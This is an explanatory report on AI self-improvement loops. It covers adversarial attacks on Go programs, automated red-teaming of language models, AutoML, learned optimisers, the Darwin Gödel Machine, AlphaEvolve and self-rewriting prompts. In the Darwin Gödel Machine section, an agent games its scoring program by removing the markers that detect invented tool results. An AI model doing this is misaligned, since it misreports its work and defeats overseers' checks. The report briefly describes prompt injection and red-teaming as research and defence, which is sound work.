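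The protection doesn't reliably extend to other attacks either. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at various strengths. Under the most damaging attack in each case, accuracy was below random guessing. For image classifiers, then, adversarial training mostly fixes one weakness, and the model loses some of its general ability in the process.

### Attacks and defences in Go

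Go should be an easier case. The rules determine who won, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a program need not give up normal playing strength to become robust, since a perfect player would have both. The best programs also play far above human level.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by AlphaZero-style self-play. They trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of it. The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end games too early. Training this adversary took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

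A simple rule about when KataGo could pass completely stopped the first adversary's attack. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. This adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72 per cent of the time.

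The adversary otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs but loses to the adversary, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. This complicates the spinning-top account of Go from an earlier section, in which cycles matter less as players approach perfect play. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without computer help.

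From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. A later version won all 50 games against the original adversary with just 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that same version, even when it ran 4,096 simulations per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) continued the contest against newer versions of KataGo. They also ran nine rounds of their own, in which a defender trained against the latest adversary and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The last column of the table gives the adversary's total training compute, including compute inherited from earlier adversaries, as a share of the defending program's.

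| Defending program | Adversary | Simulations per move | Adversary's wins | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New type of attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
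| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |

(Wang and colleagues had put the cost of the original attack at 14 per cent. The table uses the later estimate.)

Every defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. When KataGo's developer added positions from the two attacks of late 2023 to the training data, the attacks' win rates fell from 65 to 3 per cent and from 91 to 0 per cent. Yet a new variant of the ring attack beat the May 2024 version of KataGo. Training that variant took less than 1 per cent of KataGo's training compute, not counting the compute the adversary had inherited.

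The nine rounds provided some protection. The newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games when the defended program used 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched more deeply, with 4,096. The ninth-round adversary did better, still winning 42 per cent at 65,536 simulations.

The defence also seems to have weakened the program's ordinary play. When both sides used 4,096 simulations, the undefended original beat the final defended version in 66 per cent of games, a lead of about 115 Elo points. Training adversaries to find weaknesses took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defenders could learn from.

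Human players see the ring attacks as one trick, which they can always answer by capturing the small group inside the ring first. The defended programs seem to have learned the particular variants they trained against instead of that general idea. A different network design didn't help. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, and a retrained adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same flaw never exposes it. More varied attacks that take less compute might help. So might training against a population of opponents, as AlphaStar did with its exploiters.

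### Testing and retraining language models

Language model developers use automated testers, often language models themselves, to find prompts that make a model break its safety rules. They then train the model on the failures. According to *Transient Turn Injection* (2026), MART, a system introduced by Ge and colleagues, reduced safety violations by up to 84.7 per cent in four rounds of testing and training without making the model less helpful.

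If every round had removed the same share of the remaining violations, that share would have been about 37 per cent. Out of 100 initial violations, the four rounds would have removed about 37, 23, 15 and 9. This is a gain ratio of about 0.63, so the loop saturates when progress is measured in violations removed. The same progress accelerates when measured by the average number of attempts per violation, which is the problem with percentages described in the first section. Either way, the result covers only the kinds of failure the tester looks for.

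Repairing a language model seems to reduce its general ability less than repairing an image classifier does. *ARES* (2026) repaired a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, after automated testing had exposed its mistakes. Its average score on safety tests rose from 93.2 to 97.6, with negligible effect on general chat and reasoning. The repair worked, but it didn't make the model better at anything else.

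*GPT-Red* (2026) describes what is probably the largest effort so far, a tester that OpenAI trained by self-play and used to make GPT-5.6 more robust. The tester trained mainly on attacks such as prompt injections, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. It trained less on images, long conversations and attempts to get around content rules. OpenAI's researchers call the process a "flywheel" for safety, because the current tester makes the next models more robust and future testers can do the same for later ones.

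That describes a feedback loop, but evidence that it compounds is missing. Robustness improved when the researchers jointly increased the tester's search effort, the compute for self-play and the number of training environments, all of which come from outside the loop. General progress in AI may not substitute for these inputs, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust.

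A contest can also continue without either side gaining a lasting lead. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) followed eight generations of attack and defence programs on a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks defeated earlier defences, countermeasures recovered some of the losses, and some failures persisted throughout. Each platform had only one run, so it is hard to know how typical this is.

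### Environments that get harder

Adversarial training can also use an environment generator to search for tasks that the agent can't yet do but could learn, rather than for inputs that break it. This variant has the best chance of raising general ability, and it resembles the proposer–solver methods in the previous section.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the algorithm's steps. POET starts with one obstacle course and one agent. From time to time, it makes new courses by randomly altering those on which the paired agent has reached a minimum score, up to a fixed maximum number of courses. Each agent trains on its own course, and POET also tests it on every other course. If an agent does better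 on another course than the agent paired with that course, a copy of it replaces the paired agent.

These transfers matter because the best route to a hard course may lead through a course that looks unrelated. POET solved many courses that an agent couldn't learn by training on them directly or by following a curriculum that moved towards them step by step. This is good evidence that a generator can extend an agent's abilities without a stronger teacher. POET's developers saw the potential for such systems to produce new abilities "without bound", but they tested POET only in this two-dimensional walking world.

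A generator that earns its reward simply from an agent's failures has an easy way to cheat, which is to build impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED to prevent this. It trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and rewards the generator for the difference between their scores:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

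If a maze has no exit, both agents score 0 and the regret is 0. If the maze is trivial, both score 1 and the regret is again 0. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist 0.2, the regret is 0.7. The generator therefore gets the most reward for tasks that are possible but that the protagonist hasn't mastered. As the protagonist learns the simple ones, the generator has to build more complex ones to keep getting rewarded.

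Agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments, without further training, than agents trained on random or purely hostile ones. That is a gain in general ability, at least within one kind of world. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which extends the method to two-player games and chooses the environment and the opponent together.

PAIRED's training signal can fade for two reasons. First, the antagonist is also learning, so a solvable task has zero regret if neither agent can solve it yet, and the generator isn't rewarded for proposing it. Second, if the protagonist learns to act optimally in every environment the generator can build, regret is zero or less everywhere and the protagonist has nothing left to learn from the loop. Further progress would require a richer simulator, which only people could supply in these experiments.

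## AutoML: automated search for architectures and optimisers

In the loops covered so far, people chose the training method, and only the data or the opponents changed. Automated machine learning (AutoML) searches for parts of the method itself. It can search for a network's architecture, meaning its layers and how they connect. It can also search for a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, or for an optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into weight changes.

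### A loop inside a loop

An outer search proposes a candidate architecture or optimiser. An inner loop trains a model with it and scores the trained model, and the search uses that score to choose the next candidate.

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small recurrent network, called the controller, to search for architectures. The controller wrote each architecture as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in every layer. The system trained the resulting network for 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images and scored it on 5,000 images held back from training. Reinforcement learning then made the controller more likely to repeat choices that had scored well.

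The controller improves during a search, so this is a real feedback loop. But the search produces an image classifier, which can't design networks. A second search on a new problem would start again with an untrained controller. The controller was also trained with Adam, a standard optimiser designed by people.

Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, a building block of the language models of the time, and found one that beat the standard type, which their own controller used. They could have rebuilt the controller from the new cell and searched again, but instead they tried the cell in Google's translation system, where it improved translations slightly. A better controller would have helped only by reducing the number of candidates needed, since each would have taken just as long to train.

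After the search had tried 12,800 architectures, its best image classifier had an error rate of 4.47 per cent, compared with 3.74 per cent for a similar network designed by people. The researchers then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error to 3.65 per cent. Another human-designed network, which used a technique left out of the search, reached 3.46 per cent.

The search also required a lot of computation. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) puts it at 800 graphics processors for two weeks, or about 11,200 processor-days. Later methods let all the candidates share one set of weights instead of training each from scratch. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, report that this reduced the computation for a search to roughly that of fully training one network. People invented weight sharing, so the reduction did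 not come from the loop.

### What random search revealed

Li and Talwalkar also tested how much the search strategy contributed. They picked architectures at random, dropped the weak ones early in training and compared the best one with the published result of ENAS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10, random search had an error of 2.85 per cent and ENAS 2.89. On a small language benchmark, random search had a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS 56.3. A stronger method, DARTS, still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

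Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker baseline, the average of eight random architectures with no search. They tested eight methods on five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 cases, the architectures that the method found did worse on average than the random ones. The table shows how much various changes mattered on CIFAR-10. All rows except the second are for the DARTS search space.

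| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Simplest and most elaborate training recipes | more than 3 |
| Best search method and its random baseline | 0.7 |
| Worst and best of 214 random architectures | 1.4 |
| Expert-chosen and deliberately cruder operations | 0.2 |
| Same architecture with two random seeds | 0.1 on average |

Most of the gain therefore came from people, who had written good training recipes and limited the search to networks that nearly all worked well. This left little room for the search to improve accuracy. The 214 random architectures had an average accuracy of 97.03 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 10 random architectures should score about 97.4 per cent, the best of 100 about 97.6 and the best of 1,000 about 97.8. Each tenfold increase in computation adds less than the one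 before, and part of each gain comes from lucky random seeds.

Search can still be useful in some settings. In Zoph and Le's own comparison on recurrent cells, with a space of about 6 × 10¹⁶ designs, their controller clearly beat random search.

### Searching from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed most of the human-designed parts. Its search assembled complete learning algorithms from 65 mathematical operations, most of them familiar from high school. Each algorithm consisted of three short programs, one to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer.

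Good algorithms are extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, with restricted operations and program lengths, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable. The researchers therefore used evolution, which repeatedly takes a few programs from a population, copies the best one with a random change and discards the oldest.

Evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight contributed to an error, when it could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs. With the wider set of operations and 10,000 parallel processes, it found an algorithm that distinguished pairs of CIFAR-10 categories with 84.1 per cent accuracy. A hand-designed two-layer network scored 82.2 per cent after tuning with the same total compute.

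That is impressive for a search that began with empty programs, but the baseline was decades behind current practice, and the search space couldn't express convolutions, a standard component of image classifiers. The researchers also had to find, by hand, expressions that happened to produce a good setting for the training tasks but would have failed elsewhere, and replace them with tunable constants.

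### The Lion optimiser

The best-known practical product of this approach is the optimiser Lion, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The search started from AdamW, the most widely used optimiser, and evolved short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. Each candidate trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's specialised chips, and the whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. In a random search, the best of more than two million programs was still clearly worse than AdamW.

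For each weight, Lion keeps a running average *m* of past gradients, which measure how the error changes with that weight. With a new gradient *g*, it calculates

*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*),

and moves the weight one fixed step against *u*. (It also shrinks all weights slightly, as AdamW does.) The sign is +1 or −1, so weights with tiny and huge gradients move equally far. AdamW also tracks the typical size of each gradient, so it has to store two numbers per weight where Lion stores one.

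Human choices shaped the result here too. The real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger than the test tasks. Half of the searches soon began to overfit, finding programs that did better on the small tasks but worse on larger ones. The researchers tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger, and kept only those that beat the baseline at both sizes. They then simplified the winner by hand, removing functions that made no difference, such as an arcsine.

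The search's progress levelled off after about 300,000 programs, and a second round, started from the best of them, produced further gains. The second round had a better starting point, but it changed and selected programs in exactly the same way as the first.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion could cut the compute for pretraining image models up to fivefold, and Google used it in its search advertising system. The benefits for language models were smaller. A 7.5-billion-parameter model trained with Lion averaged 61.7 on 21 language-understanding tasks, against 61.3 with a standard optimiser.

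Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven carefully tuned optimisers on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion and the other methods that treat each weight separately were all close to AdamW, with an average speedup below 1.2. The fastest were hand-designed methods such as Muon and Soap, which use the matrix structure of the weights. They were 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on small models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

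Lion may do better in other conditions. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that it gained from larger batches (more examples per update), as Chen and colleagues had reported. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) treats it as an open question whether any optimiser found by automated search will transfer from small tasks to full-scale training.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

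Learned optimisers are the main exception to the rule that a discovery doesn't improve the system that found it. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that takes gradients as input and outputs changes to another model's weights. Its own weights need training too, so one learned optimiser can train the next.

To train a learned optimiser, researchers slightly change its weights at random, use it to train a model and measure how well the model does. They then try the opposite change. From many such comparisons they estimate which changes improve the optimiser, and an outer optimiser, usually Adam, updates the weights accordingly. The process becomes recursive when a learned optimiser replaces Adam as the outer optimiser.

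In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) used Adam to train an optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, then used that optimiser to train new ones of the same design from scratch. The new optimisers improved about as quickly as they did under Adam for the first 10,000 updates, then got worse. The second generation was therefore no better than the first, although the first had never been trained on a task like training an optimiser.

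A few months later, in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) removed Adam completely. They started with ten random optimisers and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, together with the optimiser that was training it.

At first the optimisers learned slowly or diverged, as expected when random networks control the training. After several days, they matched Adam when it used one learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster, and by the end of the ten-day run they beat Adam even with a learning rate tuned for each task. The run used a cluster of 500,000 processor cores.

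This is a rare example of a loop that sped up while its tasks and computing power stayed fixed, so its gain ratio was probably above 1 for part of the run. But it began with optimisers that barely worked, and many processes with a ceiling speed up at first. In logistic growth, for example, the gains increase until the halfway point and then shrink. Ten days of training can't show where the ceiling was. The tests also used the kinds of tasks the optimisers had trained on, and compared the optimisers with Adam at training ordinary models, so they don't show that the optimisers trained one another faster than Adam would have.

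### VeLO and the failed second generation

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) then trained *VeLO*, a much more ambitious optimiser, using about 4,000 chip-months of compute, and compared it with Adam-style baselines. On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task and was more than four times as fast on about half.

The learned optimiser VeLO did worse on tasks outside the range it was trained on. It fell behind the baseline optimisers on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. When the researchers used VeLO with one method for teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot only learned to stand still.

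An independent test was also disappointing. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five standard optimisers, at their default settings, on four larger tasks. VeLO reached the lowest training loss on only one task. VeLO also requires the length of the run in advance, and changing that number could determine whether it reached a target in time.

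VeLO's developers also used it to train a new copy of its own design, on about 4,000 machines. The copy improved at first, but training diverged after about 500 updates. At its best, the copy matched tuned Adam on just over half of the tasks, so it was clearly worse than the original. VeLO was better at training the simpler 2020 design, which kept improving for the three days of the test but didn't overtake tuned Adam either. The researchers concluded that self-improving optimisers were "currently out of reach", because training an optimiser was too unlike the tasks that VeLO had learned from, even though those had included some tasks of that kind.

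Learned optimisers have since become more reliable and now take far less compute to train. *Celo2* (2026) describes one that took 4.5 processor-hours to train and beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) improved performance on long runs with less than seven processor-hours of training. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) was trained on runs of only 160 steps but worked on language tasks for 100,000 steps.

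These advances came from better designs and training procedures that people devised. They make another attempt at self-training much more practical, but they aren't evidence that one generation of optimisers can produce a better one.

### Automated search in current training

Hand-designed optimisers still lead in large-scale language model training. Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters trained on trillions of tokens.

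Tuning a few settings may be the most useful kind of automated search. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe could double the training speed of a model with 100 million parameters. None of the new optimisers they tested trained more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Developers of large models now commonly tune settings on small models and extrapolate the trend, which saves a lot of compute but doesn't improve the tuning method itself.

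Teams of language-model agents have begun to take over the search for new update rules. *OPTScientist* (2026), for example, limits its agents to a special programming language to avoid invalid programs. Unlike Zoph and Le's image classifiers, a language model trained with a better optimiser could become better at this search.

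## Models that rewrite training code and agent software

A language model can search for improvements to any program that a computer can run and score. The model proposes a change to the code, the computer runs the new version, and a test scores it. A control program stores the good versions and puts some of them, with their scores, into the prompt for the model's next proposal.

Developers have applied this loop to three targets. In the simplest case, the model improves a training program, such as code that trains a small language model. The small model then trains faster, but the model proposing the changes stays the same.

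A model can also improve its scaffold, which is the software around it, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it uses them. A better scaffold can help the same model propose better changes, so part of the gain contributes to further improvements. But the model's weights stay fixed, and they limit what any scaffold can achieve.

Finally, the loop can improve the weights of the model that proposes the changes. Only this makes that model more capable, and it usually requires an expensive new training run.

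### From proofs to tests

The idea of a self-rewriting program is older than language models. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which works on a task while also searching for proofs about its own code. It changes its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility, meaning its average expected score on its goal. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes, the machine can rewrite even the part of itself that searches for proofs.

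A Gödel machine's proofs rule out harmful changes if its formal description of itself and its surroundings is accurate, but they don't make gains compound. The machine could prove an endless series of improvements, each half as large as the last.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), self-rewriting systems became workable only with powerful language-model agents, which rely on tests instead of proofs. Suppose a developer wants to give a coding agent a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a model with billions of weights uses it on tasks nobody has seen yet. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that proving such a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, since a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. It is much easier to add the tool and test how the agent performs.

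But test scores can be wrong by chance. An agent that solves 40 per cent of tasks in the long run can easily score anywhere from 28 to 52 per cent on a random sample of 60 tasks. A search that tests many agents and keeps the highest scorers will tend to keep lucky agents as well as good ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

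In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its test attempts, proposes a feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

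After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing reported bugs in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent found sensible engineering improvements, such as replacing one passage in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best, so some of the gain probably came from using more computation on each task.

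Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows the best scores, in per cent, on the subsets of tasks used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

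The third row is the most important for this report because it shows the results without recursion. The original agent kept editing other agents but never benefited from the edits. It still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, so ordinary search accounts for around 60 per cent of the improvement and self-modification for the rest. Without self-modification, the gains also tapered off sooner.

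The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better editors. It was 51 per cent in the full SWE-bench run, compared with 32.5 per cent when the original agent made all the changes. But the comparison is fairly small. The 10-point advantage on Polyglot is a difference of five tasks out of 50.

The DGM's design assumes that an agent that scores better at coding is also better at modifying itself. The Polyglot experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because the new software barely helped the model that did the editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents, while OpenAI's o3-mini took the tests. When the researchers ran the final agent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3 per cent, against 32.0 for the original agent. The assumption is more plausible on SWE-bench, where Claude did both jobs.

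The agent software evolved on SWE-bench did transfer well to a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0 per cent and the evolved one scored 59.5 per cent.

The system could also cheat. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop an agent from inventing results for tools it had not used. The agent's software added hidden markers to its records whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring program counted a result as faked if the model had written those markers itself. After only two modifications, one new agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the scoring program unable to detect invented results. The runner-up scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually inventing fewer results. This kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see the scoring code.

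A SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and it is unknown whether a longer run would keep producing improvements. The model's weights and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The researchers suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program and update the model, but they didn't try this.

### Improving the improver

Later systems change how the search works. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants instead of its own score, because an agent with a mediocre score can have strong descendants. The machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a program with access to the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine, but in practice the program can only estimate that value. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026)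 describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

The most relevant successor to the original DGM is *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the DGM, a fixed, human-written procedure turned an agent's test records into instructions for the next change. A hyperagent can also rewrite that procedure. This matters most outside programming, where getting better at a task such as reviewing papers doesn't make an agent better at editing software.

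Hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored them to coding. They also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training simulated robots. As they improved, they added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked.

The researchers then took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robot tasks and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at producing improved agents. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes modifications rather than the part that does the tasks. This is good evidence that a loop can improve its own method of improvement, which the learned optimiser VeLO in the previous section failed to do.

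Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept the models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents fixed. Their results aren't evidence that the gains grow from round to round, and they say the results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, helps train the model it runs on. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which two versions of Gemini propose changes to a program and user-written code scores the results. The faster version supplies many ideas, and the slower, stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. A database keeps promising programs for later prompts.

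One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training by splitting them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. The rule only changes how the kernel divides the work, so a bad rule would slow the kernel down without making its results wrong. The researchers used half of the matrix shapes for the search and kept the other half for testing.

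The kernel ran 23 per cent faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had designed. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent.

The second figure is much smaller because the kernel accounts for only part of the total time. If "23 per cent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel takes about 19 per cent less time. That would cut the total by 1 per cent if the kernel originally took up roughly 5 per cent of it. In that case, even cutting the kernel's time to zero would save only about 5 per cent.

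This target was probably better than average, too. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact (*Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*).

AlphaEvolve performs better with a stronger underlying model, so speeding up Gemini's training can in turn improve AlphaEvolve, but only by very little. Google could use the time saved to train the next Gemini for about 1 per cent longer, which would make it only slightly better at finding further savings. If every round cut training time by another 1 per cent, ten rounds would cut it by less than 10 per cent in total. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that each round of this feedback takes months.

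The AlphaEvolve paper also suggests a more direct route: distilling the performance AlphaEvolve reaches through long searches into the next base model. This would resemble AlphaZero's cycle of search and training, but the paper presents it as a next step, not a result.

The loop has also saved Google's engineers time. Tuning the kernel took days instead of several months, according to the paper, or instead of weeks, according to the announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources on average.

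A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design chips, and that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether a second round helped as much as the first.

### Making small training runs faster

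In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much simpler version of the same loop. A coding agent repeatedly edits one file of training code for a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better than before.

Karpathy left the agent running for about two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019) by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The transfer to a larger model is encouraging, because a five-minute training limit could easily favour tricks that help only at the start of training. But the agent's own model did not get better at research during the run.

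Anthropic runs a similar test on each new version of Claude. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass the tests for correct results. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

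That is a large improvement at a well-defined engineering task, but it doesn't mean that training a leading model has become 52 times cheaper. The figure depends heavily on how slow the original code was. If Claude's final version takes one minute, it is 52 times as fast as starting code that takes 52 minutes, but only 4 times as fast as starting code that takes four. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, and considers the comparison between models, or with a human, more informative.

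Companies have already spent years tuning the programs that train their largest models, so those programs have much less waste left to remove. AlphaEvolve's results fit this pattern. It doubled the speed of Klarna's training but cut Gemini's training time by only 1 per cent, where it worked on a single component that specialists had already tuned.

The rise from 3 to 52 isn't a gain ratio either, because each version of Claude gets the same task and the test doesn't feed the faster code into the training of the next version. The later models did better because of everything that went into making them, including human research, data and compute. Claude also contributes to that work, and wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged as of May 2026, but the test doesn't measure its contribution separately.

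### Rewriting without an outside test

All of these systems use a score that the model doesn't set. Stroganov (2026) removed that score in *When LLMs Modify Themselves* and gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a draft, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it, wrote another or declared itself finished.

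In a third of the 54 runs, Stroganov asked the models to create a better version of themselves and let them decide what "better" meant. In the others, he asked them to make themselves happier or gave them no goal.

Two Claude models stopped by themselves in every run, usually after a few rewrites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, stopped in only one of its nine runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rewrites, and it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but typically about 30 per cent of its distinct words were new each time. In the fiftieth version, for example, GPT-4o changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and described this as a significant improvement.

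To check such claims, Stroganov took questions from the models' own tests and generated new answers with the old and new prompts. The same model then compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, without being told which prompt had produced which answer. Stroganov counted a preference only if it was the same both times.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
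|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

None of the sampled GPT-4o rewrites made a detectable difference. GPT-5.1's rewrites more often made its answers worse, because its prompts grew long and its answers became wordier and less concrete. Most of the Claude models' gains came from the first rewrite, which replaced an empty prompt. They made only six later changes in total, of which two made the answers better, two made them worse and two made no difference.

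The audit is small, and a weak judge could miss real improvements. GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, so it may have been choosing by position rather than quality. A judge this unreliable also can't guide a self-improvement loop. The models wrote 631 notes explaining their decisions, but none of the notes mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance, and no model repeated a test to check.

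## How much AI has sped up AI research

The loops in the previous section each improved one program or one agent. An AI laboratory also hires people, buys chips and chooses which experiments to run, so speeding up one part of its work may do little to speed up the whole. Estimates of the overall effect vary widely, largely because they measure four different things: how much code a laboratory writes, how much each researcher gets done, how fast research advances and how fast the models improve.

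The speedup from AI at a single laboratory can differ depending on what is measured. Suppose AI helps researchers write eight times as much code, and this makes each of them twice as productive. Research might then go only about 1.5 times as fast, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. If half of the models' improvement comes from larger training runs and half from research, the models would improve about 1.25 times as fast.

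### Code written

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's newly merged code, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

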